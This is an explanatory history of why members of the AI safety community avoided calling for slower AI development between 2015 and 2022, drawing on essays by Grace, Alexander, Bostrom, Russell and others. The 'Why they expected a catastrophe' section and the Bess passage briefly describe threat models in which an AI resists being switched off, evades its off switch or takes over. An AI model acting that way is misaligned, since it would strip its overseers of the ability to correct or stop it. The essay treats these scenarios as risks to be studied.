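# The taboo on advocating AI slowdown inside the AI safety community, 2015–2022

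## Who made up the AI safety community, and what would slowing AI have meant?

The AI safety community was a loose network of researchers, funders, forum writers and laboratory staff who worked to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It formed in the 2000s, largely around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by 2015 it had institutes, rich donors and friends among the leaders of major AI companies. Many of its members thought AI might end humanity, possibly within their own lifetimes, but between 2015 and 2022 few of them publicly argued for building it more slowly.

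Two essays from 2022 best introduce the disagreement. *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (August), by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was the fullest defence at the time of the community's usual position against pushing for a slowdown. Alexander argued that a campaign against AI companies would mostly hurt the careful ones. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, was the fullest critique. Grace went through the reasons people had given her for leaving the idea alone and thought most of them were too weak to justify doing so.

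### The people and the institutions

The oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its later name in 2013. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, where his long series of essays introduced many readers to AI risk.

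The AI safety community included several university centres. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and from 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell led the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, which began work in 2014, focused less on research than on holding conferences, circulating open letters and giving grants.

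Money was scarce at first. Before 2010, small donors supplied a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget, according to the forum post *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*. Then effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, took up AI as a cause. Its main funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 grants from Open Philanthropy of $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, a laboratory that was itself building advanced AI. The movement also supplied recruits. The career-advice project 80,000 Hours pointed graduates towards the field, and the EA Forum gave effective altruists a place to argue about it, much as LessWrong did for Yudkowsky's readers.

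The rest of the community worked inside the companies. Alexander counted the safety teams at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, among the biggest anywhere. Their members worked in the same offices as capabilities researchers, whose work makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

It is debatable whether all this amounts to one community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes overlapping groups that had merged into a single "epistemic community". They shared values and ways of producing knowledge, through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical papers, and prize competitions. The paper distinguishes this community from the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on harms AI systems already cause. *The perils of AI safety's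 insularity*, from the news outlet Transformer, likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Grace was more guarded, saying that she had seen the community only from one person's perspective and that conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might have gone differently. Anyone who generalises about what "the community" believed has a similarly partial view.

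### Why they expected a catastrophe

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, located the danger in deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. The community's fear had little to do with machines becoming conscious and malevolent. Roughly, the argument is that designers give a system a goal that leaves things out, because nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. If the system is weak, its owners can notice and correct the resulting mistakes. A system that can out-plan its owners may reach the goal in ways they did not foresee, and it has a reason to prevent them from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The mistake could then be permanent. Dafoe and Russell credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem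 clearly in 1960 and added that no one had solved it since.

The community used "alignment" to mean the unsolved problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Its members worried most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and about the superintelligence that might follow.

Estimates of the danger varied, but even the moderate ones were high. Alexander cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from building AI too fast at 10 per cent, compared with 0.0001 per cent per century for an asteroid impact. People outside the community were worried too. Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that about half of those surveyed were more pessimistic than she herself was.

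### A short chronology

- July 2014: Oxford University Press brought out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The book made the subject respectable to many people who had never read a forum post about it.

- 2–5 January 2015: the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers and safety advocates in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its own account, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows how small this world was. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Grace, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's research director, were among the guests. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that no one's remarks would circulate without permission. Within days, as CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015)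 records, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter asking for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month.

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in commitments and with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. The founders wrote that the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it might do were equally hard to fathom.

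- May 2020: OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which was ten times as many as any earlier language model of the same "non-sparse" type. It could take on a new task after seeing a few examples in plain text, and the researchers attributed much of the improvement to sheer scale.

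- Early 2021: a group of former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic, with Dario Amodei, one of the authors of the GPT-3 paper, as chief executive. In May Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million of investment. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped to pay for the Puerto Rico conference, led the round, and Moskovitz took part.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) presented as a free research preview. It had 100 million monthly users two months later.

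Grace's essay came out 22 days after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT didn't prompt it. She had already been arguing with people about the question for many months.

### What counts as slowing down

Grace used "slowing down AI" much more broadly than the worldwide ban the phrase can suggest. She included anything that lowers the overall speed of AI progress, such as a general fall in funding. She also included shifting effort away from the work that leads most directly to danger, for instance by moving people and money from very large models to other projects. Finally, she included halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which for some systems could mean never building them. A pause or moratorium, which stops a defined kind of work for a time, belongs in this last category.

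Cutting general AI funding requires no agreement about which systems are dangerous, but halting a category of work requires both that agreement and some standard of proof for deciding when the work may resume.

Slowing AI could involve undramatic measures. Grace listed persuading researchers, funders and chip manufacturers to stop pushing AI forward, or paying or shaming them into stopping. Governments might restrict the supply of computing power. Laboratories might publish less of what helps their rivals, or agree in advance on when they would stop a line of research, as biologists did for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s.

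Much of the confusion over what the community supported comes from three positions that sound like slowing AI down and were respectable throughout the period.

The most common position was a resolve not to speed AI up. On this view, someone who feared the technology should think hard before devoting a career or a fortune to making it more powerful. This resolve applied only to one's own contribution, whereas active slowing means trying to change what other people do, which creates opponents. The boundary is blurred, because a gifted engineer who stays out of the field leaves it a little slower than it would have been. Grace included abstention as the mildest entry on her list and noted that people often considered it already. But a few abstentions do not much change the pace of a large and growing industry.

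Another was differential progress, the policy of getting protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. The idea goes back to Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could influence the rate at which technologies arrive and perhaps their order. The full definition, which Nielsen (2024) reproduces in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is to retard dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, so slowing was part of the idea from the beginning. But Nielsen says people often shorten it to working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones, which a person can do without opposing anything. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), has a similar emphasis.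 It opens with the danger that fast technological development will produce powerful AI before society is ready, and its remedies include philosophical sophistication and better institutions for cooperation.

The idea of differential progress left open whether AI counted as a dangerous technology or a protective one. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because he thought it would help against other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. Grace equated differential progress with her idea of shifting effort to less risky work, and granted that it had received serious attention. The practical difference is whether anyone tries to move people and money out of dangerous work or only adds more to protective work.

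Some people thought the time to slow down would come later. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said in remarks quoted by Alexander that he had always imagined pausing the push for performance as superintelligence came close, so that the best mathematicians could examine the systems in detail and perhaps prove things about their limits. Grace knew of others who were thinking about coordinating a slowdown at some future point, such as deployment. People who held this view had already accepted that slowing down could be right and feasible, but they had put it off. In Hassabis's version, the people running the laboratories would decide, at least at first, when to pause.

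By Alexander's description, many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. Yet most of them were not trying to delay it, and when he wrote about AI safety, the question readers asked most often was why not. This reticence predated 2015. In a 2014 passage that Nielsen quotes, Russell wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he thought both infeasible and misdirected. It struck Grace that people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence good enough to be trusted with the world dismissed slower development because it would mean coordinating too many others.

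The topic was never entirely avoided. By the time Alexander wrote, he could cite posts such as *Slowing Down AI Progress Is An Underexplored Alignment Strategy*. Grace complained specifically about the lack of serious thought about slowing AI now, and under that name. She agreed with lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. She wrote that this might explain much of the missing discussion, but that the taboo would itself need explaining.

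## What did people say in public about the pace of AI from 2015 to 2021?

If there was a quasi-taboo on advocating an AI slowdown, people should have published little in favor of one. The record from 2015 to 2021 mostly fits this, with some exceptions. Published views ranged from those of a researcher at the community's main funder, who worked out how faster AI might leave humanity safer, to those of a neuroscientist outside the community, who demanded a ban. Most of what insiders wrote falls between these positions, and the people who plainly asked for a halt were mostly outsiders. Some of the best-known documents don't mention speed. That omission is weaker evidence of a taboo than an argument against slowing down, because a group can leave a subject out of a joint statement for many reasons.

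### Could faster AI make the world safer?

Beckstead (2015) made the argument for speed in *Differential Technological Development*, a post on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Nick Beckstead had come there from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He thought a safe and very capable AI might protect people from other threats that could wipe them out, so if it arrived sooner and went well, humanity would spend fewer years exposed to those threats. He had sometimes heard the opposing argument, that speeding up AI would be harmful because safety work was not far enough along.

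Bostrom's 2002 argument for promoting superintelligence was similar. He added, in a passage reprinted in the EA Forum explainer *Differential technological development*, that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever they did, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them.

To compare the two effects, Beckstead used a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median respondent gave humanity a 19 per cent chance of going extinct by 2100, with 5 percentage points coming from advanced AI and the other 14 from everything else. Beckstead spread the 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that a safe advanced AI would make the remaining danger negligible. Getting AI a year sooner would then remove 14/85, or about 0.16, of a point of other risk. The two effects cancel out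 if the lost year of preparation raises the risk from AI by the same amount, from 5 points to about 5.16, which is a relative increase of 3.3 per cent. The break-even increase is 16.5 per cent for a speed-up of five years and 33 per cent for ten.

Beckstead could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model how much risk a lost year of safety research would add, so he gave an example. If twenty more years of research would cut AI risk from 5 points to 2.5, each lost year would add 0.125 of a point on average. This is a little less than the 0.16 it would remove, so faster AI would slightly reduce the total risk.

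This result depends heavily on the survey's low estimate of the risk from AI. If Ord's later estimate of 10 per cent replaces the survey's 5 and nothing else changes, a lost year adds 0.25 of a percentage point to the risk from AI and still removes only 0.16 from the other threats. With the same guess about research, speeding AI up stops reducing total risk once AI is roughly half as dangerous as all the other threats combined. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on differential progress, commented under the post that he put the risk from AI at close to ten times the rest, so on his estimate the model still counted against speeding AI up. Anyone else who considered AI the main threat to humanity should have drawn the same conclusion.

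Beckstead listed eight limitations and said he had little confidence in the survey's estimates. He noted that other dangers will probably not arrive at a steady rate. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and atom-by-atom manufacturing in 2060, speeding up AI would not reduce the danger from the manufacturing. He also noted that nuclear weapons could stay dangerous even after safe AI exists. His analysis left out which country or organisation would develop advanced AI first, and whether preparation does more good in the last years before advanced AI than in the early ones.

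Beckstead concluded only that the net effect of faster progress was unclear. But he also wrote that Open Philanthropy generally presumed economic and technological development to be good. A funder who held that presumption and thought the net effect unclear had no particular reason to oppose AI progress. Leading insiders knew the argument, since Bostrom, Ord and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy all reviewed the draft, although Beckstead warned that the reviewers did not necessarily agree with it. Grace was still hearing a version of the argument in 2022.

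Another reviewer, Paul Christiano, later a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that the overall speed of progress mattered much in the long run. In an essay quoted in the EA Forum explainer, he wrote that if someone magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, people would enjoy those years a lot more, but the same history would follow a hundred years early. Christiano was writing about progress in general. Applied to AI, his reasoning implies that if gaining a century matters little in the long run, a ten-year delay would matter little too, and even a small cut in the chance of extinction would justify it.

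### Bostrom on cutting research funds

Someone could accept all this and still think delay was impossible. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

He imagined a policymaker who wants to cut a field's funding because she worries about a hypothetical technology it might lead to. The scientists protest loudly that the cut is futile because someone will develop any technology that is feasible, and that this is more certain the more powerful the technology promises to be.

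The explainer *Differential technological development* makes clear that Bostrom reported this objection but rejected it. The conjecture is about whether a capability arrives, but he thought it also matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He thought that turning "funding spigots" on or off can affect all of these. So someone can believe the conjecture and still want a dangerous technology to come later.

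Bostrom also noticed that scientists almost never use this argument, that foreigners will do the work anyway, against a funding increase. One explanation he offered was self-interest. But he also saw how a well-meaning person might reason this way. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everybody. If someone will build it regardless, the harm comes either way, and even an altruist may as well collect the benefit. His parody of the altruist ends with "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!"

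In this passage, one of the community's most prominent members explicitly defended trying to influence timing, a year before the period begins. The defence was abstract, since the policymaker's field is hypothetical and the passage does not discuss the budget of any AI laboratory. The same chapter also presents an argument for haste, in a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". Someone who cares only about people already alive has a reason to want superintelligence soon, since most of them will otherwise die of ordinary causes before it can help them. At the end of the book, Bostrom instead gives priority to reducing existential risk, at least from an impersonal point of view.

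### Two joint statements that left speed out

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015), is short and cheerful. The signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They described a cycle in which even small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts more investment, and they did not object to it. They thought AI might help to end disease and poverty. They asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, alongside the research that makes it more capable.

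They cited the pace of the field as a reason for urgency. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the open letter on the institute's website, arguing that rapid progress made safety research timely. Galef treated that pace as a given to prepare for.

The letter neither recommends nor rejects slower progress. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Grace signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on. A text that all of them could sign was unlikely to call for a slowdown, so the omission is very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky or Bostrom privately wanted.

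Two years later the institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar in California, the site of the biologists' meeting of 1975. The outcome was a list of 23 points, Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Its preamble takes the continued development of AI for granted and looks forward to the opportunities. Several of the principles bear on pace without mentioning it:

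- Principle 5 is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. OpenAI took up the same worry about races in its Charter the following year.
- Under principle 21, planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of the risks, including existential ones.
- Principle 23 reserves the development of superintelligence for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity.

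Principle 22 comes closest to calling for a slowdown. Under it, systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Grace's definition of slowing down covers any rule that requires safety before a particular development, so the principle could be stretched to include a slowdown, but it does not explicitly call for one. A laboratory could comply by testing carefully without slowing its work. MIRI reported in its newsletter that its staff had signed the principles.

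Alexander attended and described some of the discussion behind the list in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The conference discouraged him from reporting who said what. Some of the lawyers and political scientists were thinking about arms races. A team close to superintelligence should have time to test it, but if two teams are level and the first to finish wins a great deal, both will probably skip the tests. Alexander took this to suggest regulation within countries and cooperation between them. He called most of the principles "generic platitudes".

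The word "taboo" also came up in one of the best-received talks at Asilomar, but it referred to a taboo on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret from his professor, then later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. So in early 2017, people in this field were still applauding the idea that they could discuss the danger openly, which is far short of discussing whether to stop.

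One Slate Star Codex reader approved of the contrast with 1975. He wrote that the biologists had banned a number of techniques that laboratories now use routinely and had merely delayed science in a few areas, whereas the AI conference sounded more like an exchange of ideas than an effort to restrict research. A commenter who worked with synthetic DNA replied that some of the restrictions were still in force. The institute eventually addressed pace in March 2023, when it called on laboratories to pause the largest training runs for at least six months.

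### Russell on banning AI

Stuart Russell discussed stopping AI development in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers. He belonged to both the AI safety community and the AI research field, whose standard textbook he had co-written. He began with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have outlawed advanced machines, and explained why he did not expect anyone to follow their example.

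Part of his answer was that people would be giving up human-level AI, whose economic value he put in the thousands of trillions of dollars. He expected the momentum behind the research to overwhelm philosophical objections. He also thought a ban would be very hard to enforce, because progress towards general-purpose AI happened mainly on whiteboards, as researchers posed and solved mathematical problems. Nobody could know in advance which equations to forbid, and the researchers who made progress were often working on something else.

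Russell, an insider, is arguing explicitly against a ban, and in 2019 his argument was reasonable. His point about whiteboards soon became weaker. A year later, OpenAI's researchers attributed much of GPT-3's improvement to scale, which requires chips, electricity and money, and a government can notice those far more easily than an equation. His point about the benefits still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the progress happens. But both points concern a ban, and a state that cannot outlaw an idea may still be able to slow AI down by reducing a grant or capping the size of a training run.

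### Who asked for restraint?

Insiders who wanted more time tended to ask for it indirectly. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggested easing the AI arms race so that developers would take fewer risks and have longer to plan. He looked to MIRI's research, better philosophy and better institutions to gain that time, none of which required confronting a company. His main concern was suffering that an AI's own computations might cause, which set him somewhat apart from colleagues who worried first about extinction.

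In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had worked on AI safety for years, examined why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger. One of his explanations was conflict of interest. He argued that researchers whose careers and stock options depended on unobstructed development reasonably feared that any concession would lead to slower progress, a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or an outright ban. He compared them with the tobacco industry. He did not propose a moratorium himself in that passage.

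Elon Musk was blunter. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before a disaster happened. He argued that competitors would crush any company that held back alone, so regulators should make all companies pause until the regulators were satisfied that it was safe to proceed. This is clearly a call for a slowdown by Grace's definition.

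It is harder to say whether Musk counts as an insider. He had paid for much of the early research, CSER listed him as an adviser, and he had signed the 2015 letter. He was also a celebrity with businesses of his own, and when he spoke to the governors he was still co-chair of OpenAI, one of the companies such a rule would have covered. His remarks are evidence against the claim that the community was wholly silent, but he was speaking for himself, and no institute in the community had made the same request.

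Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, reached a stricter conclusion from outside the AI safety community. In a book appendix, *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagined a robot that repeatedly makes itself cleverer, faster each time, until within weeks its designers no longer recognise it. Bess did not think safeguards could solve this, because he argued that a machine with a real will and intelligence of its own would sooner or later find a way round its off switch or reinterpret its built-in morality. A machine that could not do so would be only a sophisticated automaton, safer but much less useful. He concluded that people should indefinitely defer creating autonomous, human-level machines, until they were completely certain the machines were harmless.

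Hardly any technology could meet a standard of complete certainty, and the choice Bess offered is too stark, since a machine might be able to escape its constraints but not want to. Alignment researchers are trying to build roughly that kind of machine. Even so, his premises were close to the community's. He had read some of the same people, and pointed his readers to Bostrom's work and an interview with Russell, but concluded that nobody should build such a machine. He again urged humankind to refrain in *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020).

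Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, went furthest. On 30 June 2021 he published an essay in his newsletter called *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*. The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where it refers to an ancient revolt against thinking machines, and it recalls the same Samuel Butler whom Russell had used to argue the other way. Hoel wanted society to treat AI research as it treats human-animal hybrids. He proposed banning strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, while allowing narrow systems. A passage of the proposal quoted in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, a reply by the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, would require a company to show that its system could not pass certain general tests, was specialised in some fundamental way, and was not conscious as humans are.

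Hoel's reasons differed from the community's. He thought one could argue as easily for a future of great hospitals and endless leisure as for one in which robots hunt people to death, and he did not want his case to depend on which forecast was right. He held that strong AI was immoral in itself, an abomination that its owners would in effect keep as a slave. In a later essay, *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, he complained that effective altruists, rationalists and others who worked on the long-term future often missed the obvious goal of keeping humanity human. The movement reasoned in probabilities and expected value, so his argument was not easy to take up, even for members who liked the conclusion.

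His practical argument was closer to what people in AI safety needed. Replying to readers of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he conceded that nobody could stop weak AI, but he thought strong AI might be stoppable. Systems that improve with scale need so much computing power and expertise that only very large technology companies can train them, and governments routinely regulate large companies. This bears on Russell's point about whiteboards, and two years later it described how the field worked better than Russell's point did.

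Hoel also cited the ban on biological weapons as a precedent, claiming that no major state had an active programme. This was too optimistic, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran an enormous secret programme for nearly twenty years. Biological weapons also offer far less commercial reward than AI.

De Vries raised a more basic objection, that the only way to learn that a system cannot pass a test is to build it and test it, and by then the forbidden system may already exist. He also estimated that self-driving cars could save at least 135,000 lives a year, a tenth of the world's road deaths, and did not think society should give up such benefits. The first objection is stronger, because Hoel's rule allowed specialised systems, which might well include self-driving cars, but gave no way to recognise a forbidden system before someone built it. De Vries also thought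 a ban was unnecessary because several institutions, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, were already looking after the ethics of AI.

Some of Hoel's readers wanted more than he did. One proposed pausing all AI research for a few centuries, arguing that the benefits would still be available afterwards. Another, who had founded a group to raise awareness of existential risks, saw nothing odd about regulating AGI in principle but thought it would be very hard in practice. He wrote that too few people knew about the danger, that rules on research or software seemed too easy to evade, and that controlling hardware looked difficult.

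| Person or body | Year | Position on pace | Reason | Explicit or omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, Open Philanthropy (inside) | 2015 | Faster AI might lower total risk; net effect unclear | Fewer years exposed to other dangers | Explicit |
| Future of Life Institute, open letter (inside, with many outside signatories) | 2015 | None | Sought safety research alongside capabilities research | Omission |
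| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles (inside, with many outside signatories) | 2017 | None on speed; strict controls on self-improving AI | Concern about races and existential risk | Omission |
| Russell (inside) | 2019 | Against a ban | Lost benefits; too hard to enforce | Explicit |
| Bostrom (inside) | 2014 | Delaying dangerous technologies can make sense | Timing and circumstances matter even if arrival is certain | Explicit, about technology in general |
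| Tomasik (inside) | 2015 | Against speeding up; more time to plan | AI far riskier than other threats; possible suffering | Explicit |
| Musk (donor and adviser, partly inside) | 2017 | Regulators should make all developers pause until it is safe | No company can hold back alone | Explicit |
| Bess (outside) | 2020 | Refrain from building superintelligent machines | Truly autonomous machines will escape control | Explicit |
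| Hoel (outside) | 2021 | Ban strong AI | Immoral in itself | Explicit |

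## Why did safety researchers fear alienating machine learning researchers?

One reason insiders gave for keeping quiet about the pace of AI was that they expected a call for a slowdown to offend machine learning researchers, the people who build AI systems by training them on data. They thought the safety community could not risk that. This concern had little to do with whether slower development would be safer. Someone could believe that ten extra years would save the world and still not ask for them, if asking would fail and lose the community friends.

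### What the safety community needed

The AI safety community needed recruits, and most would have to come from machine learning because aligning an AI system takes much the same skills as building one. Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that most AI researchers outside safety were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects, and he called them "neutral-to-positive" about safety. A campaign aimed at a few companies could alienate these people too, because they generally like AI research.

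The safety community also needed credibility. An official who hears that AI may kill everybody will probably ask an AI expert whether this is true. A commenter under Grace's essay recalled that President Obama, late in his second term, asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that the conclusion was to ignore it because the threat was not immediate. The story is second-hand, but governments commonly consult experts this way. Yampolskiy complained that AI experts are the wrong people to ask, since someone who knows all about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. But officials are unlikely to distinguish between expertise in building AI and expertise in its safety.

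Finally, safety researchers needed machine learning researchers to cooperate, because a safety technique has no effect unless the people building a dangerous system use it. The laboratories could also give safety researchers access to their newest models.

A call for slower progress asks AI researchers to do less of something they enjoy and are paid for. Grace noticed that the work attracted even people who feared the outcome, since learning how minds work well enough to build one is a deep and interesting project. A researcher who feels attacked may decide that safety people are enemies and discount whatever they say next, even on subjects unrelated to slowing down. A failed call for a slowdown could therefore leave the safety community worse off than if it had said nothing.

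A successful attempt to slow AI might be worth a lot of ill will from researchers, so the argument against trying depends heavily on expecting failure. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety in Boston, predicted both failure and ill will in a passage that Grace quotes. He thought regulation to slow AGI research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Someone more optimistic than Byrnes about the politics would have more reason to risk alienating researchers.

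### Mockery from 2014 to 2016

The insults were not imaginary. In 2014 Bostrom's book and warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking put AI risk in the newspapers, often beside a picture of the Terminator. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and one of the best-known people in machine learning, compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.)

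Yampolskiy later compiled a list of the abuse, including "technopanic", "pseudoscientific", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". He also reports that after a paper described how somebody might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior researchers privately contacted its authors, worried about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI. The episode suggests that some researchers saw any discussion of danger as a threat to their funding.

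Most of the people who were ridiculed had not asked for slower AI. The open letter of January 2015 called for more safety research and praised the benefits of AI, and Ng made his joke two months later. Since calls for research had drawn a Luddite prize, a safety researcher could reasonably conclude that calls for a slowdown would draw a harsher response. But one could also conclude that mildness had given little protection, and that speaking bluntly would therefore do less extra harm than it seemed. The first conclusion had better evidence at the time, because many prominent AI researchers had also signed the mild letter.

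It is less clear how much of the scorn came from machine learning researchers. The Luddite Award came from a policy group. "AI weenies" and several of the other mocking phrases came from Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer. Ng was a leading researcher, but his one remark does not show what the rest of the field thought.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute addressed the underlying problem in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He distinguished extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to change what AI researchers do regardless of what they want, from intrinsic measures, which try to make them want to build beneficial AI. Previous work had concentrated on extrinsic measures. Baum thought intrinsic measures were at least as important, because researchers' attitudes can determine whether a constraint succeeds. For example,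 a ban on a type of experiment is much easier to enforce if researchers agree with it, and researchers who resent it will look for ways around it.

For this reason, Baum wanted advocates to study the social psychology of AI researchers. In another passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that the idea of superintelligence may threaten people's sense of their own worth, and that they absorb such information better when that sense is secure. His points leave room for restrictions, but they suggest winning researchers over before imposing them, or at least at the same time. They also give a reason to think that restrictions imposed on a hostile profession would achieve less than their supporters hoped.

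### Enemies, oilmen and climatologists

In April 2022 the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc argued that people who thought alignment was nearly hopeless should try to persuade researchers at places like DeepMind to stop. Baum warns about this kind of effort. lc had already tried it with members of EleutherAI, a collective that released large language models openly. They argued politely for about an hour, and some members conceded that publishing a particular piece of capabilities research had been a bad idea.

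Byrnes replied in the comments that if he had a magic wand, he might wish for top AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research had got further, but he opposed asking them to. He imagined a believer in AI doom who accuses a capabilities researcher of hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the believer to leave him alone. When someone else later offers a better argument, the researcher dismisses it because he thinks it is the same stupid argument he has already heard.

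Byrnes recommended treating these researchers as future allies. He wanted safety people to explain their case clearly, argue in good faith when the subject came up, and keep doing research that might make the case more rigorous. He granted that some reasonable people had followed all the arguments and still put the probability of doom below 10 per cent. He also worried that sabotaging capabilities research would attract people who enjoy sabotaging enemies, and he did not want them in the movement.

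Byrnes thought the conversation with EleutherAI had probably gone well because its members already believed in the danger. Another commenter added that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those beliefs. So lc's success with a sympathetic audience is weak evidence about how the big laboratories would react. Byrnes's own evidence, though, is an imagined conversation in which the safety advocate opens with an insult. It supports a rule against insulting people, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show whether a civil request to slow down would do similar damage.

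Alexander opened his essay by imagining oil companies and Greenpeace as two wings of one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. AI capabilities and AI safety people mixed in roughly this way. If the safety side declared war on the AI companies, he wrote, AI researchers as a profession might start to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life. He thought safety people might still convert a few researchers, but that it would be harder.

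AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog reply, changed the comparison by likening AI safety researchers to environmentalists who believe in clean fossil fuels. On this view, safety researchers think AI is the most important thing about the future, perhaps even more than capabilities researchers do, so it is no surprise that the two groups share a community and that safety researchers sometimes start AI companies. The reply called for more people like the advocates of alternative energy, who want long-term progress but don't accept that anyone must build AGI. If this is right, safety researchers were reluctant to offend AI researchers partly because they agreed with them about where the world was heading, and their reluctance was less calculated than Alexander's version suggests.

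Environmentalists have survived decades of hostility from the oil industry and won some laws. A commenter under lc's post, who had argued for years against calling for a slowdown, explained why AI safety could not do the same. He pointed out that governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuel emissions even though climate scientists almost all agree about the long-term harm. He thought AI was in the position fossil fuels would be in if climatology did not exist as a separate field and the only acknowledged experts on their long-term effects were petroleum engineers and oil executives.

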